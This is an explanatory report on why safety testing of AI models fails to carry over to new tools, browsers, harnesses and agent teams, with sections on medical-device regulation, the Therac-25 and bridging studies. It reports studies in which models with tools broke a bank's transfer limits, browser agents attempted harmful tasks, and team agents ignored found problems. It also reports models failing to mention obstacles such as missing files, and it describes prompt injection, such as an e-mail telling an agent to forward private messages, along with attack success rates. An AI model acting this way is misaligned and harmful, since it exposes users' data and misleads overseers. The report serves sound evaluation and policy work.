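In this experiment, the tool versions of the requests named specific tools, while the chat versions did not mention tools. A request to look something up in a records system may sound like an authorised employee's routine work, while the same request in chat may sound suspicious. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of having tools from the effect of this wording.

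Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, kept the wording the same and changed only whether the model had tools. The model worked for a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger payments to avoid the limit. A violation meant giving advice that broke the rules in the text-only version, and attempting or completing a prohibited transfer in the version with tools.

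| Type of request | Llama 3.1, text only | Llama 3.1, tools | Mistral 7B, text only | Mistral 7B, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | None reported | 0% |
| Described as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | None reported | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims special authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Claims an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The paper's abstract says both models complied perfectly in text, but its detailed results show that Mistral did not. Tools did not change Mistral's violation rate in emergencies. In most other cases, violations rose sharply with tools even though the wording was the same, so wording cannot explain the whole gap.

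A model without tools also has an easy reason to decline a transfer, so the text-only version is a less demanding test. Both models are much weaker than current ones. Llama broke the rules in 63% of plain requests, where nothing in the wording encouraged it to, so it may just have been bad at applying them.

An earlier experiment suggests that the harness as a whole affects whether a model attempts harmful tasks. *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested models available in 2024 on 100 harmful tasks. GPT-4o attempted 12% of them in chat and 74% as an agent using a web browser. Again, the browser requests were worded slightly differently, for example to include an address for an e-mail.

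But when the researchers gave the browser wording to models that had simple tools and no browser, the models were about as safe as in chat. They also put a long web page before each chat request, which made only one of the eight models noticeably less safe. So neither the new wording, the tools nor the length of the input was enough by itself to produce the browser result. A browser agent combines all of these with its own instructions and a history of earlier actions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that safety training had not included this combination.

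The size of the problem also depended on the model. As browser agents, Claude 3 Opus attempted 11% of the tasks and Llama 3.1 attempted 10%. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) cites another study in which a model refused every malicious task, but a web agent built on it failed to refuse 46.6% of them.

Simple tools made little difference in Kumar and colleagues' tests but a large difference in Yu and colleagues'. This is probably because the browser tasks in the first study were openly harmful, while the bank requests in the second looked like ordinary work but broke a rule. Safety training may teach a model to refuse requests for fraud with or without tools, yet do little to make it obey a transfer limit.

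The wording of a request also affects whether a model opens a web page, especially the part that says what the user wants done. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) asked seven open-weight models to open a web page and use it for a harmful purpose. Replacing the requested action with a neutral one raised the rate at which the models opened the page by an average of 19 percentage points. Replacing the topic changed the rate by 8 points, and removing words that asked for more detail changed it by 7.

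About a third of the tool calls the models made in response to harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same reply. Counting only tool calls would also have been misleading, because Mistral-7B opened the page for 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models, but gave harmful answers from memory to many of the rest. Overall, 67.2% of its answers were harmful, the third-highest rate.

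Nawal and colleagues also tested whether more safety training in text would carry over to tool calls, as it had partly carried over to speech. They trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless answers. Afterward, three models opened the page for harmful requests 20 to 62 percentage points less often and still opened it for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. In the other four, the training reduced harmless tool use or made the output unusable. They trained each model only once, so the results might differ if the training were repeated.

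### Instructions hidden in web pages and e-mails

In all of these tests, the harmful request came from the user. An agent can also receive harmful instructions from the material it reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the day's e-mails, one of which tells it to forward private messages to a stranger. The model receives the user's request and the e-mail in the same stream of text, and it may follow the e-mail's instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and a test in which the user writes all of the input cannot measure it.

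Test results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show how much the risk can depend on the setting. According to VentureBeat's account of the system card, the developer's report on its tests, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

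The number of attempts also matters. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts about 86% of the time. The actual rate was lower even after 200 attempts, so attacks must have kept failing in some scenarios while succeeding quickly in others. The two rates match 11 and 8 out of 14, which suggests the number of scenarios may have been small.

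*Prompt Injection Robustness* summarises the results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, and for two older models. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Operating a computer, one attempt | Using a browser, no safeguards | Using a browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
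| Mythos Preview | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The browser rates probably count test scenarios in which at least one attack worked, since they all correspond to whole numbers out of 148, while the computer rates cover single attempts. Opus 4.6's rate was more than four times as high in a browser as when operating a computer, but this doesn't show that it was four times as vulnerable there. The table is better evidence of the difference between models, and of the effect of safeguards, than of the difference between the two settings.

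Anthropic points out that browser agents can fill in forms, click buttons and download files, all of which an attacker could exploit. VentureBeat reported that attacks on a later model, Opus 4.8, hijacked its browser agent 31% of the time before safeguards engaged.

Newer models resist prompt injection considerably better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios using Anthropic's own software. The true success rate in similar scenarios could still be about 2%, and the result may not hold when another company runs the model in its own browser software. On a separate test by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

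VentureBeat compared safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported prompt-injection results for four settings, OpenAI for one and Google for none. OpenAI's test covered connectors, which link a model to outside services, so a good score on it would not show how the model handles a hostile web page.

### The harness is part of what is tested

Safeguards in the harness can matter more than the choice of model. In Anthropic's tests of its browser extension, 8.0% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded with no added safeguards, and 1.4% succeeded with improved safeguards. For the smaller Haiku 4.5, the rate fell from 12.0% to 2.4%, so attacks succeeded less often on Haiku 4.5 with the improved safeguards than on Opus 4.5 without them.

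Changing the written instructions can also have a large effect. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than the previous model, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Developers who use the same models in another coding program do not automatically get those instructions.

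Anthropic found a similar difference between its chat service, claude.ai, and its API, which lets developers connect the model to their own software. It reports that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the claude.ai system prompt than through the API with no system prompt, and that the claude.ai prompt also improved the later Mythos 5.1. For Mythos 5, Anthropic largely dealt with weaknesses in areas such as child safety by updating the claude.ai prompt, and planned to address them when training later models. Until then, a company using the API would need to write equivalent instructions itself.

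This difference led to a dispute over election advice before the US midterms. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (NPR, 2026) described a test of seven chatbots by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was about one in three for Claude and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it had found comparable results on the public website. If so, inactive safeguards do not explain most of Claude's errors, but testing the website from the start would have avoided the dispute.

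The harness can change which model answers. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that when a Fable user asks about certain sensitive topics, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but those sessions are the most relevant to a safety test.

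The fallback model may be easier to attack than the main model. The blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own evaluations of Fable 5.1 involved the fallback model, so evaluating the main model alone would have missed them all.

### Agents working in teams

Some companies divide a task among several agents. Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, found that such teams can act less safely than a single agent, even though each member has a chance to notice another's mistakes. On software and consulting tasks, agents in teams checked for problems less often and more often ignored or deflected the problems they found. The researchers attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves the problem to someone else.

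Suppose an agent checks for a certain danger 80% of the time and always finds it when it checks. It will miss the danger 20% of the time. If three agents each kept checking 80% of the time, independently, all three would miss it in only 0.8% of cases. But if each checked only 30% of the time because it relied on the others, the team would miss the danger in 34% of cases. The model is the same in all three situations, so testing one agent alone would not reveal that agents check less often in a team.

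Srinivasan and colleagues found that naming one agent as the safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification for the team. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. A company that tests a team with a safety lead should therefore retest the team if it removes that role.

### When a model gains the ability to do harm

Evaluators sometimes conclude that a model is safe because it cannot do something dangerous, even if it tries. That conclusion can fail when the model gets better tools, although its knowledge is the same. Suppose a chatbot can write a certain kind of harmful program, but only 5% of its attempts work and it can't test them. A user without the skill to find the working version gets little help. If the chatbot can run each program and try again when it fails, it has about a 64% chance of finding a working version within 20 attempts,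 assuming the attempts are independent. Error messages could raise that chance by showing what to fix.

Developers have measured how much a harness can change one model's performance, although on harmless tasks. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, but paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because Fable's cybersecurity safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cyberattacks. A test of Fable therefore understates what the same model can do with fewer safeguards. Some users had earlier thought that Fable 5 itself had become less capable, when its harness was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

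A better harness can make a model both less likely to refuse a harmful task and better at carrying it out. *A Survey on Agentic Security* cites a study of language models asked to write malicious code. Putting a model inside a coding agent made attacks 1.6 times as successful on average. The success rate reached about 75% in projects with several files, and up to a third of the outputs ran without changes. These figures do not show how much of the increase came from fewer refusals and how much from better code, but both help an attacker.

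A poor harness can also hide a model's tendency to do harm. Before running their main test, Kumar and colleagues gave each browser agent ten harmless tasks. Agents built with SeeAct, a popular harness, could not complete all ten, so the researchers excluded it. If they had included it, some agents might have scored well on safety only because they could not operate the browser.

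## What regulators and AI developers require after a change

When a company connects a tested model to a new camera, browser or set of tools, the old evaluation may no longer apply. US medical device law has detailed rules for deciding whether it does, but developers of general AI models mostly decide for themselves. A radiotherapy machine from the 1980s shows the danger of relying on an old safety record after removing something the record depended on.

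### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven of them in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. The software contained no AI, but AECL had reused parts of it from two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and the Therac-20.

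*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) explains how the overdoses happened. X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed most of the energy. A rotating turntable put the right equipment in place for each treatment. If the machine used the high current without the filter, the patient would receive an enormous dose. The Therac-20 had independent circuits and mechanical locks to prevent this, but AECL relied mostly on software for the Therac-25.

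In March 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected the entry. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and for most of that time one part of the program did not register corrections that another part did. The turntable could therefore move to match the new entry while the beam settings still matched the old one. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and indicated that the patient had received too little radiation. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the accident. The same fault fatally injured another patient at the centre three weeks after the first accident.

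The Therac-20 had this fault too. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that fuses blew and circuit breakers tripped on his Therac-20, sometimes three times a week, whenever a new class of students started using it. After hearing about Tyler, he found that the students' unusual ways of correcting entries triggered the same bug. The bug was only a nuisance on the Therac-20 because independent circuits kept the beam off. The machine's good safety record was therefore evidence about the software and circuits together, but weak evidence about the software alone.

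AECL left software errors out of its safety analysis of the Therac-25, assuming that testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only a premarket notification for the Therac-25, not a full approval. AECL had to show that the machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. This kind of comparison works only if someone notices which differences matter. Both machines treated tumours with electrons or X-rays, so comparing their treatments would not reveal that software had taken over a job from protective circuits.

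After the accidents, AECL's correction plan added a circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software. The FDA also told AECL that "rigorous testing must be performed each time a modification is made". Fixing the Tyler bug alone would not have been enough, because a different bug caused the last overdose, in Yakima, Washington. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a quality of the system that uses the software, not of the software itself.

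The same applies to a language model whose tools sit behind access controls, like those that stopped Claude from reading passwords in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment. It also matters whether a safeguard is truly independent. Leveson's *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written thirty years after the accidents, notes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain in use.

### How a US device maker adds a new camera

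The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* puts the number of authorised AI devices at about 1,450, most of them cleared by the route now usually called a 510(k). The Therac-25 reached the US market the same way.

The maker first states the device's intended use, which covers what it does, which patients it is for and who will use it. The maker then chooses a similar device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and compares the two devices' intended use, technology and performance. FDA clears the new device if it has the same intended use as the predicate and the evidence shows that it is as safe and effective despite any technical differences.

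After clearance, the maker initially decides, without asking FDA, whether each change needs a new 510(k). It needs one if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. Under FDA's guidance on software changes, an update that only strengthens cybersecurity usually needs no new submission, while one that could significantly affect clinical performance does. The maker must document the change either way.

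FDA first cleared AEYE-DS, software that detects diabetic eye disease, in November 2022 for use with only the Topcon NW400 tabletop camera. To add the handheld Optomed Aurora, AEYE Health had to apply again, even though the algorithm was identical, using its earlier product as the predicate for comparison. Most entries in FDA's comparison of the two versions are the same, but the Aurora photograph covers a slightly different area of the retina.

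The company submitted two clinical studies that found similar accuracy with the new camera. It also tested whether the result depended on who took the photograph or which Aurora they used, by having three novice operators photograph 21 people repeatedly with two Aurora cameras. The software gave the same result in 124 of 125 pairs of repeat photographs by the same operator, 60 of 62 comparisons between the two cameras, and 39 of 41 comparisons across all three operators.

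A clearance that names a camera leaves a gap, because the camera can change without changing its name. El-Medany and colleagues warn that a successful test on one device does not guarantee the same performance after a firmware update or on the next generation of hardware. The Scottish mammography machines kept their names after the upgrade that sharply raised an AI program's recall rate. In such cases, the AI company has not changed its own product and may not know that the device has changed.

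### Agreeing on changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker carry out certain changes without a new submission for each one. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the changes, their possible effects, and how the maker will develop, test and introduce them. FDA reviews the plan together with the device. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that the guidance also covers labelling and the changes that would still need a new submission.

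FDA has long considered new equipment a suitable subject for such plans. Its 2019 discussion paper on AI devices gave the example of making software compatible with CT scanners from additional manufacturers. AEYE-DS had no such plan, according to FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2022), the public record of its first clearance.

Suppose an eye-screening company did have such a plan. The plan might allow any handheld camera with a certain field of view, provided that the company first photographed 300 patients with both the old and new cameras. It would set a minimum sensitivity and specificity and a maximum share of unreadable photographs. If a camera passed, the company could add it to the label. If the camera worked only after the company retrained the algorithm, or if a clinic wanted to use it on children, the change would fall outside the plan and might need a new submission.

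The company would have to choose the pass mark before seeing the results, so it could not lower the standard for a camera that performed poorly. FDA would rely on the company to run the test properly and to stop if the camera failed. This arrangement works best when the company can predict the changes it will want. A company can list the retinal cameras it may use in the next few years far more easily than the tools that customers may connect to a language model.

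### FDA's unfinished guidance on AI

FDA's guidance on change control plans is final, but its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life has been a draft since January 2025. FDA gave the final version second-tier priority for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the final version is now a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI, which includes language models. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that FDA had yet authorised a generative AI device.

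In August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that requests comments and does not change the rules. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that manufacturers would have to evaluate the finished device, not just the general model inside it. A developer such as OpenAI could voluntarily give FDA information about its model for device manufacturers to cite, but those manufacturers would still have to test their own products.

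Another question in the paper is how device makers should detect and respond to updates to a model that another company controls. This resembles the mammography problem, except that the model changes without warning instead of the camera.

FDA suggests judging risk by what the software does and how serious a wrong output would be. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of activity: giving information, directing a person towards an action, acting under a health professional's supervision, and acting alone. A chatbot that became able to order blood tests would therefore move to a higher level even if its medical knowledge stayed the same. Covington notes that FDA has not yet explained how much testing each level would need. The agency also asks whether agents that use tools need extra evaluation, but proposes no separate rules for them.

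Generative AI could also get worse without a clear moment of change. Lenz notes that current quality rules require makers to verify a released device again when they change its design, but generative AI may change continuously or drift. The FDA suggests repeating standard tests periodically and having clinicians review samples of the output. It may also accept more uncertainty before release if the maker monitors the device closely afterwards, though Lenz writes that the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice.

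### Whether the rules slow useful changes

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warned that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful products and discourage investment. RAPS's *GenAI*, a report from a professional society for regulatory specialists, counted more than 500 responses to the discussion paper, with widely differing advice.

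AEYE-DS, for example, was cleared for the handheld camera about 17 months after it was cleared for the tabletop one. FDA decided three and a half months after the date of the second application, so the review accounts for only part of the delay. The rest may include recruiting patients, analysing results and ordinary business decisions. Clinics that could afford only a handheld camera had to wait, and some of their patients may have gone unscreened.

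Skipping the new test would also have been risky, because the algorithms tested in Finland performed very differently from one another on Aurora photographs. Before the AEYE-DS studies, nobody could have known whether this software would be among the better or the worse ones. An agreed plan for new cameras would have been a better way to save time, because it removes a round of paperwork while keeping the evidence from testing.

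Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for AI models that academic hospitals build for their own use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that these models should be neither treated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a similar test for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include many medical devices and systems that decide who gets a loan. The provider must assess the system against the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. For a system that keeps learning after its release, changes that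 the provider specified in advance do not count, so the Act also allows something like a change control plan.

New tools, a new type of input or a new harness can count as a substantial modification, depending on their effect. The provider judges this first, and for some products, including many medical devices, an independent body must also carry out the assessment. The provider must keep detailed test records for the authorities but need not publish them. These duties were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing both dates.

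A system can also become high-risk without any change to its software. If a bank starts using a general chatbot to decide who can borrow, the bank takes on the legal duties of a provider, because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of a new model, with its own duties. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the indicative threshold at a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Connecting a model to a browser involves no training, so it would not reach this threshold even if it greatly increased the risk. The company that built the browser agent might still have duties as the provider of an AI system, especially if the system were high-risk.

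For the most capable general models, the EU's voluntary code of practice addresses the problem more directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, requires developers to give the EU's AI Office a report on each model's serious risks and why they are acceptable. Developers must update the report if a change seriously weakens that justification. The code's examples include new capabilities, access to more tools, and changes in how other systems use the model. Under the code, evaluators should also test the model with tools and a harness like those it will have in use, so testing an agent only in a bare chat window would not be enough.

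### What AI developers have promised

The three companies also have their own frameworks. OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, and Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The table compares these versions with the code.

| | Do new tools, modalities or harnesses trigger retesting? | Who decides | What the developer publishes |
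|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Yes, if they materially change the model's risks | The developer, with oversight by the AI Office | A summary of its framework and model reports, where needed to manage the risks |
| OpenAI | Yes, if a significant new feature makes the earlier report inapplicable, or if a new agent is much more capable | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Test results and reasoning for major releases |
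| Google DeepMind | Only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better | Internal review bodies | No fixed set of results; it aims to inform governments of certain serious risks |
| Anthropic | Not by themselves; regular reports cover changes in risk | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Risk reports every three to six months, with some details removed |

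Of the three rules, OpenAI's comes closest to addressing a model's move to weaker inputs or a new interface. It covers an existing model whose conditions of use have changed so much that the old report no longer applies. But OpenAI decides whether a feature is significant, and the framework does not specify whether adding speech or a browser would qualify.

Anthropic's earlier policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or after six months of fine-tuning and other improvements in getting the model to perform well. The regular reports that replaced this system work better for harnesses in one respect, because harnesses often improve through many small changes, none of them large enough to trigger a test. But a company could release a risky new tool months before the next report.

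All three frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A browser that makes a model easier to hijack through hidden instructions might not increase those risks enough to trigger a test, even if it exposed thousands of users' e-mails. Developers do test for these attacks, known as prompt injection, but they choose which results to publish. This may explain why VentureBeat found such large differences in how much the three companies reported.

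The frameworks would also work poorly if developers looked only for new capabilities. The Therac-25 became dangerous partly because AECL had removed safeguards, and a language model can become riskier when a company removes a filter or an access control. OpenAI's rule can cover such removals because its earlier report on safeguards may no longer apply. Google DeepMind's trigger covers them less clearly because it depends on capability and performance.

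### US laws and bills

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the largest models to publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. The report must list the model's intended uses and the types of output it can produce, so a new model's report would include any new ability to speak. It is less clear whether a developer would need a new report after connecting an unchanged model to a browser.

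Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, describes three major proposals. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reports that a senator has released a draft bill to give FDA new powers over AI.

### Approving a general model only for named interfaces

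If approval becomes compulsory, lawmakers could follow FDA's approach to AEYE-DS and limit a model's approval to the interfaces in which someone has tested it. A developer with approval for typed chat, for example, might need new evidence before adding speech or a browser.

The argument for naming the approved interfaces is that results from one interface have often been a poor guide to another. For example, models with tools have acted on requests they had refused in chat. Naming the interfaces would tell customers which uses the evidence covers. It would also make the developer responsible for showing that a new use is safe, rather than leaving users to discover the problems.

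However, a language model has far more possible interfaces than a retinal program has cameras. Ten optional tools can form 1,024 combinations, before anyone changes the instructions or safeguards. Customers add tools that the developer has never seen, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can connect it to whatever they like. Requiring approval for every change would also delay fixes. Anthropic dealt with several of Mythos 5's weaknesses by changing the instructions in its chat service, and a long review would have left users exposed until it ended.

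Names can also be too broad. "Browser" could mean a program that only reads public pages or one that is logged in to the user's bank. Approval for the first should not extend to the second.

Regulators would do better to approve general models for types of access. They could ask whether the model can take actions that are hard to reverse, whether strangers can put text in front of it, and which safeguards work independently of the model. A company could then add another read-only tool under a test agreed in advance, but would need new evidence before letting the model send money or removing a safeguard. FDA's proposed levels of activity are a step in this direction. For a narrow device such as AEYE-DS, naming the camera is still practical if the maker also checks for changes in the camera's software.

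## How to test a system on its new inputs

A bridging study tests whether an earlier result holds under new conditions, without repeating all the earlier work. For example, a clinic that buys a cheaper retinal camera needs to know how much its software's errors change with the new camera, and whether that change is acceptable. It doesn't have to prove again that the software can recognise eye disease.

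### The steps of a bridging study

1. Record the same cases through the old and new channels, close together in time. The patients and the correct answers then stay the same, so any difference comes from the channel or from chance. Take the correct answers from an independent source, as the AEYE-DS studies did.
2. Count non-answers as outcomes. A case that gets a result through the old channel and none through the new one is a loss.
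3. Compare the scores case by case, to see whether a new threshold would be enough.
4. Reset the threshold, if necessary, on separate cases.
5. Test the final version against a margin fixed in advance.
6. Test it in real use, with the operators, patients and working conditions it will actually have.

Recording some cases twice through the same channel also helps, because two results can differ even when nothing has changed. In *Real‐time gestational‐age estimation at 11–13 weeks using artificial intelligence*, Eisenkolb, Wright and colleagues (2026) used this design for early pregnancy scans. Two sonographers measured each fetus without seeing each other's results, and the researchers ran the AI twice per examination.

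The margin is the largest loss that users would accept in return for the benefits of the new channel, such as a lower price. Researchers calculate a confidence interval for the loss. If the whole interval is below the margin, the new channel is non-inferior. If the interval includes the margin, the result is inconclusive. An equivalence test also requires that the new channel be no better than the old one by more than the margin.

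This is stricter than finding "no significant difference". A study of ten patients will rarely find a significant difference, even if the new camera is bad, but its confidence interval will be too wide to fall within a reasonable margin.

A successful test at another hospital can't replace a bridging study. El-Medany and colleagues distinguish external validation, which uses data from a new source, from cross-device validation, which uses signals from different hardware. A heart model can pass external validation without being tested on recordings from a watch.

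### Dating a pregnancy with a low-cost probe

Doctors need to know the age of a fetus to decide, for example, when to test the mother for diabetes and whether to give steroids before an early birth. Sonographers usually estimate the age by measuring the head, abdomen and thigh bone on ultrasound images, a method called biometry. Finding the right views takes training, and many clinics in poorer countries have neither a sonographer nor a standard ultrasound machine.

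Stringer, Pokaprakarn and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of an Integrated AI Tool to Estimate Gestational Age*, tested a neural network that estimates gestational age from ultrasound videos recorded by novices. The novice moves a handheld probe across the abdomen in a series of ten-second sweeps, without seeing the images.

The developers designed the system for this weak input from the start, training the network on blind sweeps as well as on the carefully aimed images that sonographers use for biometry. According to the FDA, the research program collected more than 100,000 blind-sweep videos in the United States and Zambia. Before the trial, the team adapted the network to run on a tablet and added a check that made users repeat poor sweeps. The tablet did all the processing, so the tool avoided the slow internet connections that had delayed eye screening in Thailand.

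The trial enrolled 400 women in Lusaka, Zambia, and Chapel Hill, North Carolina. A scan before 14 weeks established the true age of each fetus. The women came back on randomly chosen dates, which spread the tests evenly over the pregnancy. At each visit, a novice with one day of training used the low-cost probe, and a sonographer then performed biometry on a high-quality machine. Neither knew the true age, and the tablet did not display the AI's estimate.

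After consulting experts in both countries, the researchers set an equivalence margin of two days. The main test covered weeks 14 to 27, when most women in poorer countries have their first appointment.

| Week of pregnancy | Women compared | Average error, AI and novice | Average error, sonographer | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–27 | 399 | 3.19 days | 3.03 days | 0.16 (−0.14 to 0.45) |
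| 28–36 | 359 | 6.07 days | 7.12 days | −1.06 (−1.72 to −0.40) |
| 37–40 | 175 | 11.54 days | 9.10 days | 2.43 (1.19 to 3.68) |

The AI easily passed the main test. The two-day margin was generous, since the AI could have passed with an average error 50% higher than the sonographers', but the result would also have met a half-day margin. From week 37, the AI was clearly less accurate than the sonographers. The interval for that difference includes two days, so the trial can't show whether the loss of accuracy exceeded the margin. Stringer and colleagues advise against using the tool that late.

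The AI gave an estimate for all but one of the 400 women in the main test. As with the handheld eye camera, this depends on users being able to repeat poor recordings.

The trial excluded women with twin pregnancies, a known major fetal abnormality or a body mass index of 40 or more. It was not designed to measure accuracy in high-risk pregnancies, such as those with high blood pressure or diabetes. Among the 97 women with a body mass index of at least 30, the AI's average error was 0.70 days larger than the sonographers' (interval 0.07 to 1.33 days).

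For a clinic without a sonographer, it is more relevant to compare the AI with the methods such clinics usually use, which estimate gestational age from the woman's last period or by measuring the height of the womb with a tape. In the main test, these methods had average errors of 7.4 and 7.1 days, more than twice the AI's. A clinic that relies on them could reasonably accept an AI that was a little worse than a sonographer.

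### Separating the probe from the operator

Stringer and colleagues compared two complete ways of dating a pregnancy, which is the comparison a clinic needs to choose between them. But their trial doesn't show how much accuracy the AI lost by using the cheaper probe, since they did not also run it on sweeps from the better machine.

*A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* (Gomes, Vwalika and colleagues, 2022) made that comparison with a different model, developed at Google. In 155 women scanned with both kinds of device, the average error was 0.45 days larger with the low-cost device (95% confidence interval 0.0 to 0.9).

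Their results also show why both probes should be tested on the same people. When sonographers performed the sweeps, the average error was 3.3 days in the 104 women with low-cost recordings and 3.8 days in the 406 with standard ones. The pregnancies in the low-cost group were probably easier to date, since biometry, always done on a standard machine, also had a smaller error in that group, at 3.8 days compared with 5.2. The difference in sweep error therefore doesn't show that the low-cost probe is more accurate.

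Gomes and colleagues set a margin of one day relative to biometry. The AI met it with the low-cost probe overall and with novices overall. But only 56 women had sweeps made by a novice with a low-cost probe, the combination a rural clinic would use. For them, the AI's average error was 0.4 days larger than biometry's, with an interval of −1.0 to 1.7 days. This result fails the one-day margin but would pass a two-day margin, so researchers who chose the margin after seeing the data could turn a failure into a pass.

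A new version of the same probe can also change the results. Butterfly Network, which makes the iQ+ probe used by Stringer and colleagues, licensed their model and obtained FDA clearance for it in March 2026. FDA's summary describes a test in which 111 women were scanned with both the iQ+ and the newer iQ3. On average, the model's estimates were lower with the iQ3, by 3.1 days at 16–21 weeks, 1.7 days at 22–27 weeks and 3.6 days after that.

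The summary compares each probe with biometry and with the date of the last period, but not directly with the other probe. Its limits for acceptable error rise from 10 days in early pregnancy to 30 days in late pregnancy, and limits this wide would not reveal a three-day shift in the average. Neither probe was consistently closer to the age based on the last period. Subtracting one probe's estimate from the other's for each woman would show whether a simple correction could remove the difference.

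All 13 operators in that test were trained doctors or sonographers, so the test doesn't confirm the earlier results with novices. The FDA cleared the tool only for trained health professionals. Its approved use also excludes managing the pregnancy and planning the delivery, although improving those decisions was a main reason for developing it.

### Results from the field

Clinicians in Malawi and Uganda were using the tool before the US clearance, according to AuntMinnie's *Butterfly releases AI-based gestational age POCUS app*. The University of North Carolina, where researchers developed the tool, says it is being used for research in 12 countries (UNC, 2026). These reports show that clinics can use the tool but give no accuracy figures.

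AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* reports on a Google model that researchers moved to new clinics in Chicago and Nairobi. They first adapted it using data from 120 women in Chicago, then tested it on 385 other women across both cities. Its average error was 4.2 days, compared with 4.5 for standard assessment, and it met a one-day margin. The error was only 0.2 days larger in Nairobi than in Chicago, although no women from Nairobi were in the adaptation data.

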